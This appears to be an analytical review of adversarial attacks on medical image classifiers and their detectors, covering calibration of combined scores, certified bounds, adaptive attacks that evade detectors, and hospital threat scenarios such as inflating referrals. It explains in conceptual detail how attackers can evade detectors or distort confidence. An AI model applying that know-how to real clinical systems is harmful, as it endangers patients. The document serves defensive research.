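Before training, the radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images, with no clear link to experience. Training helped two of them find more, but one of the two then mistrusted about half of the real mammograms. The least experienced radiologist became much worse at recognising altered images. Taking longer did not seem to help, as the two slowest readers were among the less accurate.

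A radiologist's opinion that a flagged image looks real is therefore weak evidence. In the noise-test example, with an attack share of 1%, a flagged image has a 24% chance of having been attacked. If the radiologist with seven years of experience then judged it to be real, the chance would fall to about 9%. After the same judgement from the radiologist with 14 years, it would still be about 19%. (This assumes that they would do as well on flagged images as they did before training.)

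The test was harder than clinical work because the radiologists had only the images. In a hospital they could also check earlier scans and the patient's notes, and a tumour that had vanished since last year would be suspicious. However, the radiologists knew they were looking for fakes, which made the test easier.

Zhou and colleagues did not ask for a diagnosis. A radiologist can usually still make the right one if the alterations are slight. They note that an expert may easily catch an attack that adds only invisible noise, because the classifier's wrong answer doesn't match what the image shows. But if the attacker has removed the tumour from the image, a careful second reading may confirm the wrong diagnosis, and the hospital has to go back to the original file or scan the patient again.

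## Whether the combined confidence is calibrated

A hospital that labels a diagnosis "high confidence" should know how often diagnoses with that label are correct. If it tells physicians the figure is 97%, the label is calibrated when 97% of those diagnoses are correct. For a combined score, this has to hold separately for diagnoses the attack detector flagged and those it didn't, because the physician can see whether a diagnosis was flagged.

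Suppose a system gives 1,000 diagnoses a combined confidence of 0.90, and 900 of them are correct, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. But the detector flags 100 of the 1,000, and only 36 of those are correct, compared with 864 of the 900 it doesn't flag (96%). A physician who sees 0.90 on a flagged diagnosis would trust it far too much.

A combined confidence score can have a high AUC and still be miscalibrated, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For this reason, *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* adds expected calibration error (ECE) and reliability diagrams to its tests of breast cancer classifiers. A reliability diagram plots the average stated probability in each group of predictions against the share that were correct, so a calibrated score follows the diagonal.

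The Brier score is calculated without grouping diagnoses. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A diagnosis with a stated probability of 0.97 contributes a squared difference of 0.0009 if it is correct and 0.94 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, but it depends on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

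### Turning a score into a probability

The weighted sum c − w × u is not a probability, even though its values often lie between 0 and 1. Image B in the earlier example scored 0.85 with w at 0.2 and would have scored 0.79 with w at 0.3. Neither number necessarily equals the share of diagnoses with that score that are correct. To get a probability, a hospital has to collect diagnoses whose correct labels it knows and estimate how often the classifier was right at each score.

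Logistic scaling does this with a curve that has two constants:

P(correct) = sigmoid(a + b × s)

Here s is the combined score, and the hospital chooses a and b to match the outcomes as closely as possible. If a is −6 and b is 9, a score of 0.95 becomes a probability of 0.93, 0.85 becomes 0.84 and 0.68 becomes 0.53. The hospital needs relatively few diagnoses to estimate two constants, but the real relationship may not follow this S-shaped curve.

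Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. Suppose five equal groups of diagnoses, ordered from lowest to highest score, are correct 60%, 75%, 71%, 90% and 96% of the time. The second and third groups are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both 73%. Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern, but it needs more data than logistic scaling because it can also fit steps that are only chance variation.

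Both methods give the same probability to any two diagnoses with the same combined score, even if one is more likely to be correct. With w at 0.2, a flagged diagnosis with a confidence of 0.97 and a detector score of 0.6 has a combined score of 0.85, as does an unflagged one with a confidence of 0.89 and a detector score of 0.2. With the noise test's error rates and an attack share of 1%, the flagged diagnosis has a 74% chance of being correct and the unflagged one 89%. Fitting separate curves to flagged and unflagged diagnoses solves this, but it requires flagged clean images, which are as scarce here as they are when filling in a grid.

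### What researchers have measured

One search of arXiv and one of PubMed in October 2026 found no study that used ECE, Brier score or a reliability diagram to test, on attacked medical images, a score that combines an attack detector's output with a classifier's confidence. Two searches can easily miss a paper, so such a study may exist.

DAPHne is the nearest medical example of such a score, but Babuc reports only detection rates, false alarm rates and AUCs for it. Babuc uses "calibrated" only for the choice of the detection threshold. A DAPHne score of 0.3 therefore does not mean a 30% chance of an attack or of a wrong diagnosis.

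*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) measures the calibration of a detector on ordinary photographs. The detector labels each photograph as clean or as one of five kinds of attack, including FGSM and PGD. It makes ten altered copies of the photograph, for example by flipping or blurring it, and measures how much the classifier's response changes. A small network turns these measurements into a probability for each of the six categories. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) therefore measures how reliable the probability of a category such as "PGD" is, not how reliable the classifier's confidence in its own label is.

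The ECE was 1.8% for clean photographs and between 5.4% and 6.7% for the five attacks, but only 1.6% for the whole test. A pooled ECE can be lower than the ECE of every group if overconfidence in some groups cancels underconfidence in others. The Brier score is a plain average over the images, so this cancellation cannot occur. It was 0.087 for clean photographs and 0.118 to 0.134 for the attacks. Five-sixths of the test photographs were attacked, so the overall score should be about 0.120, but Boughdiri and colleagues report 0.089. A test set with about 95% clean photographs would fit both overall figures, so they may come from a different mixture than the one the paper describes.

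An attack can also worsen the detector's calibration. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports that the ECE of detectors for AI-generated images rose substantially under attack, and that the detectors became overconfident about synthetic images they had misclassified as real. If a hospital used a detector's output as the probability q in the product rule, q could likewise be too high for images that someone had altered.

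Medical studies have measured calibration under attack only for the model's own confidence, not for confidence combined with a detector's output. *Improving Robustness and Reliability in Medical Image Classification with Latent-Guided Diffusion* (2023) reports a lower ECE for its classifier than for an ensemble of separately trained networks on two attacked datasets, one of them chest X-rays. In *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, three models that handle both images and text diagnosed 52 skin lesions. A single misleading word, written on the image or hidden in the file's metadata, cut their accuracy from about 60% to nearly zero, while their stated confidence stayed as high as before or rose. This attack differs from a slight change to the pixels. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) reports that attacks that distort only the confidence often raise the ECE more than tenfold without changing accuracy.

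### A limit on miscalibration

A different approach is to calculate how bad the calibration could become under any small alteration. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, do this for the confidence of medical classifiers, without a detector. They sort diagnoses into bins by confidence. According to their bound, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in a bin cannot exceed

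gap on clean images + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)) + L × R

The second term allows for chance, where m is the number of images in the bin and α is the accepted probability of error, 0.05. The third term allows for the attack, where R is the largest permitted alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L is how steeply the confidence can change with the pixels, measured as the largest gradient size of the confidence among the images in the bin.

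For example, a bin of 100 diagnoses might have a mean confidence of 0.95, with 92 of them correct. The clean gap is then 0.03 and the chance term is 0.14. If L is 0.4 and R is 0.1, the attack term is 0.04, and the three terms add up to a bound of 0.21. Two-thirds of the bound is the chance term, which is large because the bin has so few images.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound with R at 0.1 on 11 sets of images from MedMNIST, a public collection that includes blood cells, retinas and chest X-rays. They used three sizes of vision transformer and an older design, ResNet-18, and altered the images with random noise and four attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD. On eight familiar datasets, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins for the vision transformers. On three sets of organ images whose training and test data differ, it often held in at least 60% of bins, and never in more than 93%.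 The ranges below cover the five kinds of alteration.

| Network | Images | Share of bins in which the bound held | Average distance between the bound and the measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, smallest | Familiar | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.32 to 0.45 |
| Vision transformer, middle size | Familiar | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| ResNet-18 | Familiar | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.44 to 0.59 |
| ResNet-18 | Shifted | 0.23 to 0.57 | 0.17 to 0.32 |

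The bound is loose, as the last column shows. If the measured gap in a bin is 0.05, a typical bound for familiar images would be between 0.4 and 0.6. A physician who reads a confidence of 0.95 can conclude from this only that the accuracy is probably above about 40%.

The limits set by two simpler methods held in only 33% to 48% of the familiar bins. These methods use the gap measured on altered validation images as the limit, with no margin for chance. New images would exceed this limit about half the time even if nothing else went wrong, so much of CalCErt's advantage comes from simply having a margin.

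### Where the bound can fail

The attack term relies on the slope of the confidence at the original image, which Fillioux and colleagues describe as a first-order approximation. The slope may become much steeper a short distance away. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the confidence is 0.999 and the gradient of the logit has size 100. The slope of the confidence is then 0.999 × 0.001 × 100, or about 0.1, so if it stayed constant, an alteration of size 0.1 would change the confidence by only about 0.01. But if the logit keeps falling at the same rate, it drops from 6.9 to −3.1, and the classifier gives the opposite diagnosis with a confidence of 0.96. Using the steepest image in the bin helps, since less confident images usually have steeper slopes, but it may not help enough.

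The chance term has a different problem because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the accuracy in a random sample is likely to lie from the accuracy in the population it came from. Fillioux and colleagues use it to limit the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked ones, but an attack changes the images instead of drawing a new sample. If an attack flipped all 92 correct diagnoses in the example, accuracy would fall by 0.92, while the chance term allows for a fall of 0.14.

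A reliable attack term would fix this for confident diagnoses. As an image changes gradually, the classifier can switch diagnoses only where the two have equal probability, which can be at most 0.5. If the confidence provably stayed above 0.5, the diagnosis could not change. This guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the first-order estimate.

The derivation also covers only images whose confidence an attack cannot move out of its bin. With bins 0.1 wide, no image qualifies once L × R exceeds 0.05, so the bound applies only to attacks that barely change the confidence.

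The experiments can't show whether the bound is sound. With α at 0.05, it should hold in at least 95% of bins, but under FGSM and PGD it held in 90% to 91% for the two vision transformers in the table. Some of the shortfall could be noise, since some bins contained very few images. The bins where it held aren't strong evidence for it either, because a bound 0.4 above the typical gap would hold in most bins even if the reasoning behind it were wrong.

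The radius is also small. On a 224-by-224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 1/255 produces an alteration of size 1.52, 15 times the radius of 0.1. Changes of at most 1/255 per value were enough for Ma and colleagues to reduce the accuracy of three medical classifiers to below 0.5%. Fillioux and colleagues call their work an exploratory first step and note that it does not guarantee accuracy under attack.

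### Older work on robustness and calibration

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the problem of flipped predictions by starting from classifiers that are already guaranteed against them. Such a classifier averages its answers over many noisy copies of an image. One can use the votes to calculate a radius within which the answer cannot change, and the lowest and highest confidence an attacker could produce.

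These limits give a worst-case Brier score directly. Suppose an attacker can move the confidence anywhere between 0.70 and 0.99. The worst value for a correct answer is 0.70, which adds 0.09 to the score, and the worst for a wrong answer is 0.99, which adds 0.98. The worst-case ECE is harder to find because changing one confidence can move an image into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for it with an optimisation program that may miss the true maximum, so their ECE figures are estimates and the true worst case may be higher.

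On ordinary photographs (CIFAR-10), the estimated worst-case expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.9% for a radius of 0.05 and 56.4% for a radius of 1. Training on images altered to damage calibration lowered the ECE at radius 1 to 47.1%. To certify a combined score in the same way, a hospital would also need limits on how far an attack could move the detector score.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers were generally more overconfident on clean photographs that were easy to attack. They measured how large an alteration the CW attack needed to change each prediction, then divided the test photographs into ten equal groups by that size. Confidence exceeded accuracy in all ten groups, but the gap was close to zero for photographs that were hard to attack. On ImageNet, however, the group that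 was easiest to attack was fairly well calibrated.

This suggests that measuring how easily an image could be attacked might help correct the confidence even at a hospital that nobody attacks. But Qin and colleagues did not compare photographs with the same confidence. Photographs that are easy to attack tend to have lower confidence, and the network may be more overconfident in that range, which logistic scaling of the confidence alone could correct. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* supports this explanation, since it found that once the logits were known, a prediction's sensitivity to mild edits added almost no information about errors on clean images.

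### When the attack share changes

Even a perfectly fitted score loses its calibration when the share of attacked images changes. Huang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, use "label shift" to mean a difference in how common each diagnosis is between two groups of patients. A change in the share of attacked images is the same kind of shift, with "attacked" and "clean" as the labels.

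Suppose researchers fit a combined score on equal numbers of attacked and clean images, all with a classifier confidence of 0.97. As before, the detector has the noise test's rates and every attacked diagnosis is wrong. The fitted score gives flagged diagnoses a 0.03 chance of being correct and unflagged ones 0.92, which is accurate for that mixture. At a hospital where 1% of images are attacked, the true probabilities are 0.74 and 0.97. The ECE rises from zero to 0.075, although the classifier, detector and formula are unchanged.

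To correct the score, the hospital first adjusts the odds of an attack. By Bayes' rule, these are the odds before the detector ran multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, and only the first factor depends on the attack share. If s₁ is the share in the fitting data and s₂ the share at the hospital, then

new odds = old odds × [s₂ / (1 − s₂)] / [s₁ / (1 − s₁)]

For a flagged image in the fitting data, the odds of an attack are 0.948 to 0.030, or 31.6. Lowering the share of attacked images from 50% to 1% divides these odds by 99, giving 0.32, or a 24% chance that the image was attacked. That leaves a 76% chance that it is clean, and multiplying by 0.97 gives 0.74. If a logistic regression estimates the chance of an attack, the only correction needed is to subtract 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) from its constant.

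It is tempting to apply the same formula directly to the odds that the diagnosis is correct, using the overall share of correct diagnoses in place of the attack share. That share is 48.5% in the fitting data and 96.0% at the hospital. The results are wrong:

| | Score before correction | Corrected through the odds of an attack | Corrected through the odds of being correct | True chance at a 1% attack share |
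|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Unflagged | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.97 |

The shortcut fails because wrong diagnoses are flagged less often at the hospital than in the fitting data. In the fitting data, nearly all wrong diagnoses come from attacks, and the detector flags most of those. At the hospital, about three-quarters are the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which the detector rarely flags. Because the shortcut assumes that wrong diagnoses are flagged at the same rate in both places, it sets the confidence too low for flagged diagnoses and too high for unflagged ones, above the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

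A hospital that wants to correct its score later therefore has to keep separate estimates of the chance of an attack, the accuracy on clean images and the accuracy on attacked images. A score fitted to predict the chance of being correct directly from the two signals merges these estimates, so it would have to be refitted with weights that count each attacked image 1/99 as much as a clean one. With 1,000 images of each kind, the attacked ones would together count as about ten clean ones.

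The correction assumes that attacked images at the hospital produce the same detector scores and confidences as the attacked images in the fitting data. If the attacker uses another method, the likelihood ratio changes too, and adjusting for the share of images that are attacked cannot correct the score.

### How to test a combined score

A convincing test would divide the data by patient into three parts, for training the classifier, fitting the combined score and testing it. All images of a patient and their attacked copies would stay in the same part. Otherwise the score could look better than it is because the system had already been fitted to images of the same anatomy. Public collections don't always allow this split. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* cites a leukaemia study whose images came without patient-level records.

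The test set would include attacks not used to fit the score. For instance, researchers could fit the score with FGSM and PGD, then test it with CW, DeepFool and a version of PGD that continues after the diagnosis has changed. They would keep failed attacks in the test set, since a physician needs to know how often a flagged diagnosis is correct, whether or not the attack worked.

For each attack and for the clean images, the results would show how many diagnoses fell into each confidence level, with and without a flag, and how many of those were correct. These counts are enough to calculate the accuracy for any attack share s. Among flagged diagnoses it is

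[(1 − s) × share of clean images both flagged and correct + s × share of attacked images both flagged and correct] / [(1 − s) × f + s × d]

where f is the false alarm rate and d the detection rate. Researchers can therefore report results for shares of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% without making new images. They would compare each result with the probability the system stated after its correction for that share.

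Reporting results separately for flagged diagnoses matters because these diagnoses barely affect an overall score. In the example with a 1% attack share, giving every diagnosis a probability of 0.96, regardless of the flag, would produce a Brier score of 0.038. Using the correct probabilities, 0.74 for flagged diagnoses and 0.97 for the rest, would lower the score only to 0.036, although it would change the advice on every flagged diagnosis.

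The number of clean images limits how precisely we can estimate the chance that a flagged diagnosis is correct. With 600 clean images and 18 false alarms, the true false alarm rate could be between 1.8% and 4.7%. At an attack share of 1%, this uncertainty alone puts that chance between 0.63 and 0.81. With 10,000 clean images and 300 false alarms, the range narrows to 0.71–0.75.

Researchers can use the bootstrap to obtain such ranges for every result. They draw patients at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, to form a new set of the same size, then recalculate every result. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* uses 2,000 repetitions on its images and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Drawing patients rather than individual images accounts for the similarity between images of the same person.

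The ECE needs particular care in small groups because chance inflates it. If ten diagnoses each have a 90% chance of being correct, and the system reports 90% confidence in each, the measured gap between confidence and accuracy will still average 0.07. *Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration*, a study of heart scans, notes that the number of bins can also skew the ECE. Reliability diagrams and Brier scores should therefore accompany it.

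The same test should include the classifier's confidence alone, fitted to outcomes on the same images. If the combined score does not have a lower Brier score than this baseline when a realistic share of images is attacked, the detector has not improved the stated probabilities. The test also needs images from a second hospital with different scanners. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends reassessing uncertainty on external data.

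## Attacks aimed at both signals

To mislead a hospital that uses both a classifier and a detector, an attacker needs an image that produces a wrong diagnosis, with confidence above the hospital's cut-off and a detector score below the flagging threshold. Most of the attacks described so far were designed only to cause a wrong diagnosis. An attacker who knows how the hospital combines the two signals can search for an image that meets all three conditions, and the combined score will then rate a wrong diagnosis as highly as a right one. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack.

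*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) already described such attacks as the standard test for a defence. Recent studies of detectors for non-medical images still use this test. *GraphRectify* (2026) ends its evaluation with attacks on the classifier and detector together, and *USAD* (2026) gives the simulated attacker full access to both. Medical studies have been slower to adopt the test. Babuc left it to future work for DAPHne, and Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack on their noise test but do not report trying.

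### Ten detectors that failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They considered attackers who don't know a detector exists, attackers who know its type and training method but not its parameters, and attackers who know all three.

Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than researchers had believed, even against attackers who didn't know about them. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM, but only 81% from the stronger CW attack, with a false alarm rate of 28%. Attackers who knew everything about the classifier and detector could evade all ten. Five detectors did not force these attackers to make larger alterations, three forced slightly larger ones, and two forced larger ones only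 on simple images. Evading the inner-layer detector took an alteration 34% larger than fooling the classifier alone, but the change was still invisible.

Another of the ten detectors was kernel density, which did very well in the medical experiments of Ma and colleagues. On handwritten digits, evading it required nearly twice as much alteration, enough for people to begin to notice. On the photographs, it failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, because it scored 80% of the attacked images as more normal than the originals.

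A detector can also survive an adaptive attack because the attack is badly designed. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested switches off random parts of the network and flags an image if the output varies too much. Their first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They traced the failure to the quantity the attack minimised, and minimising a different one defeated the detector. Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

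### Whether a second signal helps

Any image that passes two checks also passes each one alone, so adding a check can't make an attack easier as long as the hospital doesn't loosen the first check to limit referrals. In the earlier example of unrelated signals, two checks that each missed 20% of attacks missed only 4% when combined.

The 4% means little against an adaptive attacker, who doesn't choose images at random and needs only one that passes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to adjust, so the attacker has many ways to try to meet the three conditions.

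A rough calculation shows what the second check costs the attacker. Take the direction of pixel changes that alters the diagnosis fastest and the direction that raises the detector score fastest, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. If both quantities change at a steady rate, changing the diagnosis without raising the detector score takes an alteration

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

times as large as changing the diagnosis alone. The factor is 1 if ρ is 0, 1.15 if ρ is 0.5 and 2.3 if ρ is 0.9. The detector blocks the attack completely only if ρ is 1. A second signal is therefore most useful if it responds to the same change that produces the wrong diagnosis, as in SafetyNet, where more confident attacks tended to be easier to detect.

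He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, measured how much an attacker must alter a CIFAR-10 photograph to fool a system that flags it if any of three detectors does. Fooling the classifier alone took an average alteration of 0.11. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, which is 60% more but still imperceptible.

They attribute the small gain to attacks that carry over from one detector to another. Of the images built to evade a detector trained on the pixels, 96% also evaded kernel density, but only 21% of those built to evade kernel density also evaded the pixel detector. Kernel density therefore added little to the pixel detector, though a system that started with kernel density would have gained a good deal from adding the pixel detector.

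He and colleagues also attacked a defence that uses agreement among many classifiers as its confidence. On handwritten digits, their alterations made every relevant classifier vote for the same wrong digit, which gave the wrong answer the highest possible confidence. These alterations were 1.81 times as large as those needed to fool a single classifier. Rectified confidence did better in the test by Pang and colleagues, where the attacker needed an alteration 2.6 times as large.

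### Hidden attacks on medical images

Kernel density, Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimension all measure the classifier's features, so a single attack might defeat all three. Yao, He and colleagues built such an attack in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), after working out why detectors catch ordinary attacks so easily.

Suppose there are two diagnoses and the attacker wants the second, which has probability p₁. Let w_i0 and w_i1 be the weights that connect feature i to the two logits. The slope of the attacker's loss with respect to that feature is

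(1 − p₁) × (w_i0 − w_i1)

The weights are fixed and 1 − p₁ is always positive, so every step of the attack pushes the features in the same direction. After enough steps, the features no longer resemble those of any clean image. Yao and colleagues found that attacks could move the features of medical images further than those of ordinary photographs.

This flexibility also makes it easier to hide an attack. Their method changes the diagnosis while keeping the features at every layer close to those of clean images with the diagnosis the attacker wants. The attacker knows the classifier but not the detector, and changes each pixel by at most 1/256 of the full range.

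The table shows the share of attacked images detected at a false alarm rate of 10%, first for an ordinary CW attack and then for the hidden version. Both are also designed to give the wrong diagnosis a typical lead over the alternatives, so its confidence should look normal. The hidden version changed at least 98.9% of the diagnoses.

| Detector | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
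| Kernel density | 99.1% → 19.6% | 98.4% → 15.7% | 100% → 14.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 97.7% → 33.3% | 98.4% → 14.4% | 100% → 21.3% |
| Support vector machine trained on features | 99.5% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 51.0% |
| Neural network trained on features | 100% → 15.1% | 100% → 5.2% | not reported |
| Variation under dropout | 73.1% → 5.0% | 94.8% → 0% | 100% → 2.7% |

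A detector that flagged images at random would catch 10%, so several of these did worse than chance. The Mahalanobis detector did worst because the attack made the images' features more typical than those of most clean images. It might catch these attacks if it also flagged unusually typical images, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an ordinary distance. The brain CT results come from only about 74 scans.

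The same experiments suggest that using two detectors can protect against an attacker who prepares for only one of them, but not against one who makes all the features look normal. On retinal photographs, an attack aimed only at kernel density lowered that detector's AUC to 0.52, but the trained neural network still had an AUC of 0.95. The hidden attack left kernel density with an AUC of 0.74 and lowered the neural network's to 0.60. The classifier's confidence adds little protection against the hidden attack, because it comes from the same features.

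Three of the same researchers earlier reported that Medical Aegis withstood an attacker who knew every detail of it. Many defences have passed their designers' own adaptive tests and then failed, so an attack by another group would provide more convincing evidence.

The noise test doesn't use the features directly, so these results may not apply to it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that it is hard to create an attack that survives noise. Work by He and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because their attacked photographs still fooled the classifier after smoothing, with alterations no larger than usual. But smoothing is more predictable than random noise, so it may be easier to survive.

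### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a theorem that helps to judge claims of near-perfect detection. The theorem covers any system that can decline to answer, including one that refers cases because of a flag, low confidence or a low combined score.

Call such a system robust for a clean image x up to distance ε if it meets two conditions. It diagnoses x correctly, and it either correctly diagnoses or refers every altered version within distance ε. Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never refers and is robust up to ε/2:

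1. Run the system on the incoming image. If it gives a diagnosis, use that.
2. If it refers the image, search all images within ε/2 of the incoming one for an image that the system accepts, and use its diagnosis.

Suppose the incoming image is an altered version of x, within ε/2 of it. The search succeeds because x itself is within range and the system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is within ε/2 of the incoming image, and therefore within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The system is robust up to ε, so its diagnosis of that image is correct too. The new classifier is far too slow to use, because nobody knows an efficient way to search through so many images.

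A claim about detection is therefore also a claim about classification, and researchers know much more about how robust classifiers can be. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The Mahalanobis detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 81% accuracy at an ε of 10/255, when the best real one had 59%. It is more likely that these detectors would fail against better attacks than that their designers had made a breakthrough in classification, since most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks.

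We can apply the same check to the medical detectors. Tramèr estimates the implied accuracy by subtracting the classifier's error rate, the detector's miss rate and its false alarm rate from 1. Babuc doesn't give the accuracy of the classifiers used with DAPHne, but if it was 95%, the results for PGD at an ε of 8/255 would imply

1 − (0.05 + 0.077 + 0.02) = 0.85

at an ε of 4/255. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, classifiers trained on attacked images had a balanced accuracy of only 57% to 74% at that size. DAPHne is therefore unlikely to do as well against every possible attack as it did against PGD.

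The noise test passes this check more easily because its attacks were smaller. Its results imply 91% accuracy for one network on chest X-rays at an ε of 0.005. The hardened classifier of Li and colleagues was right on 86% of retinal scans attacked at that size. Both comparisons are rough because the images and tasks differ.

The theorem leaves open whether reliable detection is possible. Human vision suggests that robust classification is possible, and very slow classifiers might be easier to make robust than fast ones, although Tramèr sees little evidence of this so far. The theorem also allows for a system that is safe because it refers many cases. Each clean image referred counts as an error, so a system that referred 40% of clean images would imply a classifier with at most 60% accuracy, which might not be a breakthrough.

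### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also leave the diagnosis unchanged and distort only its confidence. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo describe four types:

- An underconfidence attack lowers the confidence until the chosen answer barely leads the next one.
- An overconfidence attack raises the confidence towards 1.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones.
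- A random confidence attack moves each confidence towards a random value.

These attacks were tested on photographs and images of traffic signs. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 network and an attacker who can see only its outputs. The AUCs are for CIFAR-100. SpectralDefense detects attacks by looking for their traces in an image's spatial frequencies.

| Attack | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, traffic signs | AUC, local intrinsic dimension | AUC, Mahalanobis | AUC, SpectralDefense |
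|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.019 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary, changes the answer | – | – | 0.901 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.396 | 0.542 | 0.902 | 0.705 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.029 | 0.639 | 0.781 | 0.523 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.419 | 0.545 | 0.894 | 0.716 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.399 | – | – | – |

The overconfidence attack was the only one that raised the ECE less than tenfold, because the network was already right most of the time. On a third image set, Caltech-101, the attack lowered the ECE from 0.035 to 0.028.

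All three detectors did worse on these attacks than on ordinary ones, and some were little better than guessing. But on traffic signs, against an attacker with full access to the network, the Mahalanobis detector and SpectralDefense still had AUCs above 0.92.

The ECE can't exceed 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. It reaches this limit when every wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and every right answer a confidence of 1/K. For CIFAR-100 the limit is 0.99, but for a medical classifier with two diagnoses and 90% accuracy it is 0.55, since the confidence can't fall below 0.5.

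*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an earlier attack that makes a network more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. It can alter an image less than an ordinary attack does because it doesn't have to change any answers. Under the strongest version tested on ImageNet photographs, about 20% of one network's most confident answers were wrong, although its overall accuracy didn't fall. The attack also worked on ensembles, on Monte Carlo dropout and on a network trained to abstain.

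An attack that reversed the order of confidence scores would make referral harmful. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the hospital refers the 200 with the lowest confidence to radiologists. If an attacker gives every wrong diagnosis a higher confidence than every right one, the radiologists review 200 correct diagnoses and all 100 mistakes are among the 800 accepted cases. The error rate among accepted cases is then 12.5%, compared with 10% without referral. The classifier's overall accuracy is still 90%, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack.

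The attacker has to know which of the classifier's answers are wrong, and Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this as a weakness for large-scale attacks. In a hospital, the attacker would need someone to diagnose the patients independently.

### Overloading the reviewers

An attacker who wants to lower the confidence of every image doesn't need to know the right diagnosis. As under the veto rule, a flag from the detector would also achieve the attacker's goal. Lowering confidence is also easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence near 0.90, *Calibration Attacks* reports that lowering it by 0.10 took a median of about six queries to the ResNet-50 network, while raising it by as much as possible up to 0.10 took 31.

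The department in the earlier example processes 200 images a day, refers about 16 and has time to review 20. If an attacker caused referrals for another 20 clean images, the total would rise to about 36 and 16 cases would go unread each day. The department would have to find more radiologists, let patients wait or loosen its cut-offs. Looser cut-offs would make it easier to hide an attack on a particular patient. Physicians might also start to ignore flags if most turned out to be harmless. A sudden doubling of referrals would be easy to notice, though.

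This scenario is hypothetical. The closest published example is in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), which studies systems that assign each case to one of several experts. The paper describes an attacker who alters inputs so that an associate receives more cases and earns more. A radiology company that charges for each reading could have the same motive.

### What an attacker could do in a hospital

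These attacks all require someone to change an image before the classifier analyses it, which Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska consider a serious risk. They cite figures that more than 90% of healthcare institutions use digital image archives, many without modern security features, and that data breaches exposed nearly 50 million patient records in the United States in 2022. These figures are second-hand, and a breach that lets someone copy records doesn't necessarily let them alter scans.

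An intruder who can alter scans may have simpler options, such as swapping two patients' files or editing a report. Slight changes to the pixels make more sense for someone who controls the image but not the diagnosis, such as a clinic that submits its own scans to an insurer's classifier. Yao and colleagues also suggest that companies might attack a competitor's software to discredit it.

Limiting access to the classifier makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. In *Calibration Attacks*, underconfidence attacks designed on one type of network and used on another raised the ECE from 0.051 to between 0.10 and 0.20, compared with 0.54 for a direct attack. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier they had no access to 98% of the time by designing the attack on a substitute, though the alterations were about 2.5 times as large as with full access. When they knew the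 classifier but not the detector's parameters, 84% of their attacked images evaded the detector, and larger alterations raised this to 98%.

I think the most realistic threats are attempts to cause extra referrals, because these require little knowledge, and targeted attacks by insiders or suppliers who have access to both the images and the classifier. Reversing the order of confidence across a whole hospital seems much less likely, because the attacker would need to know the correct diagnoses.

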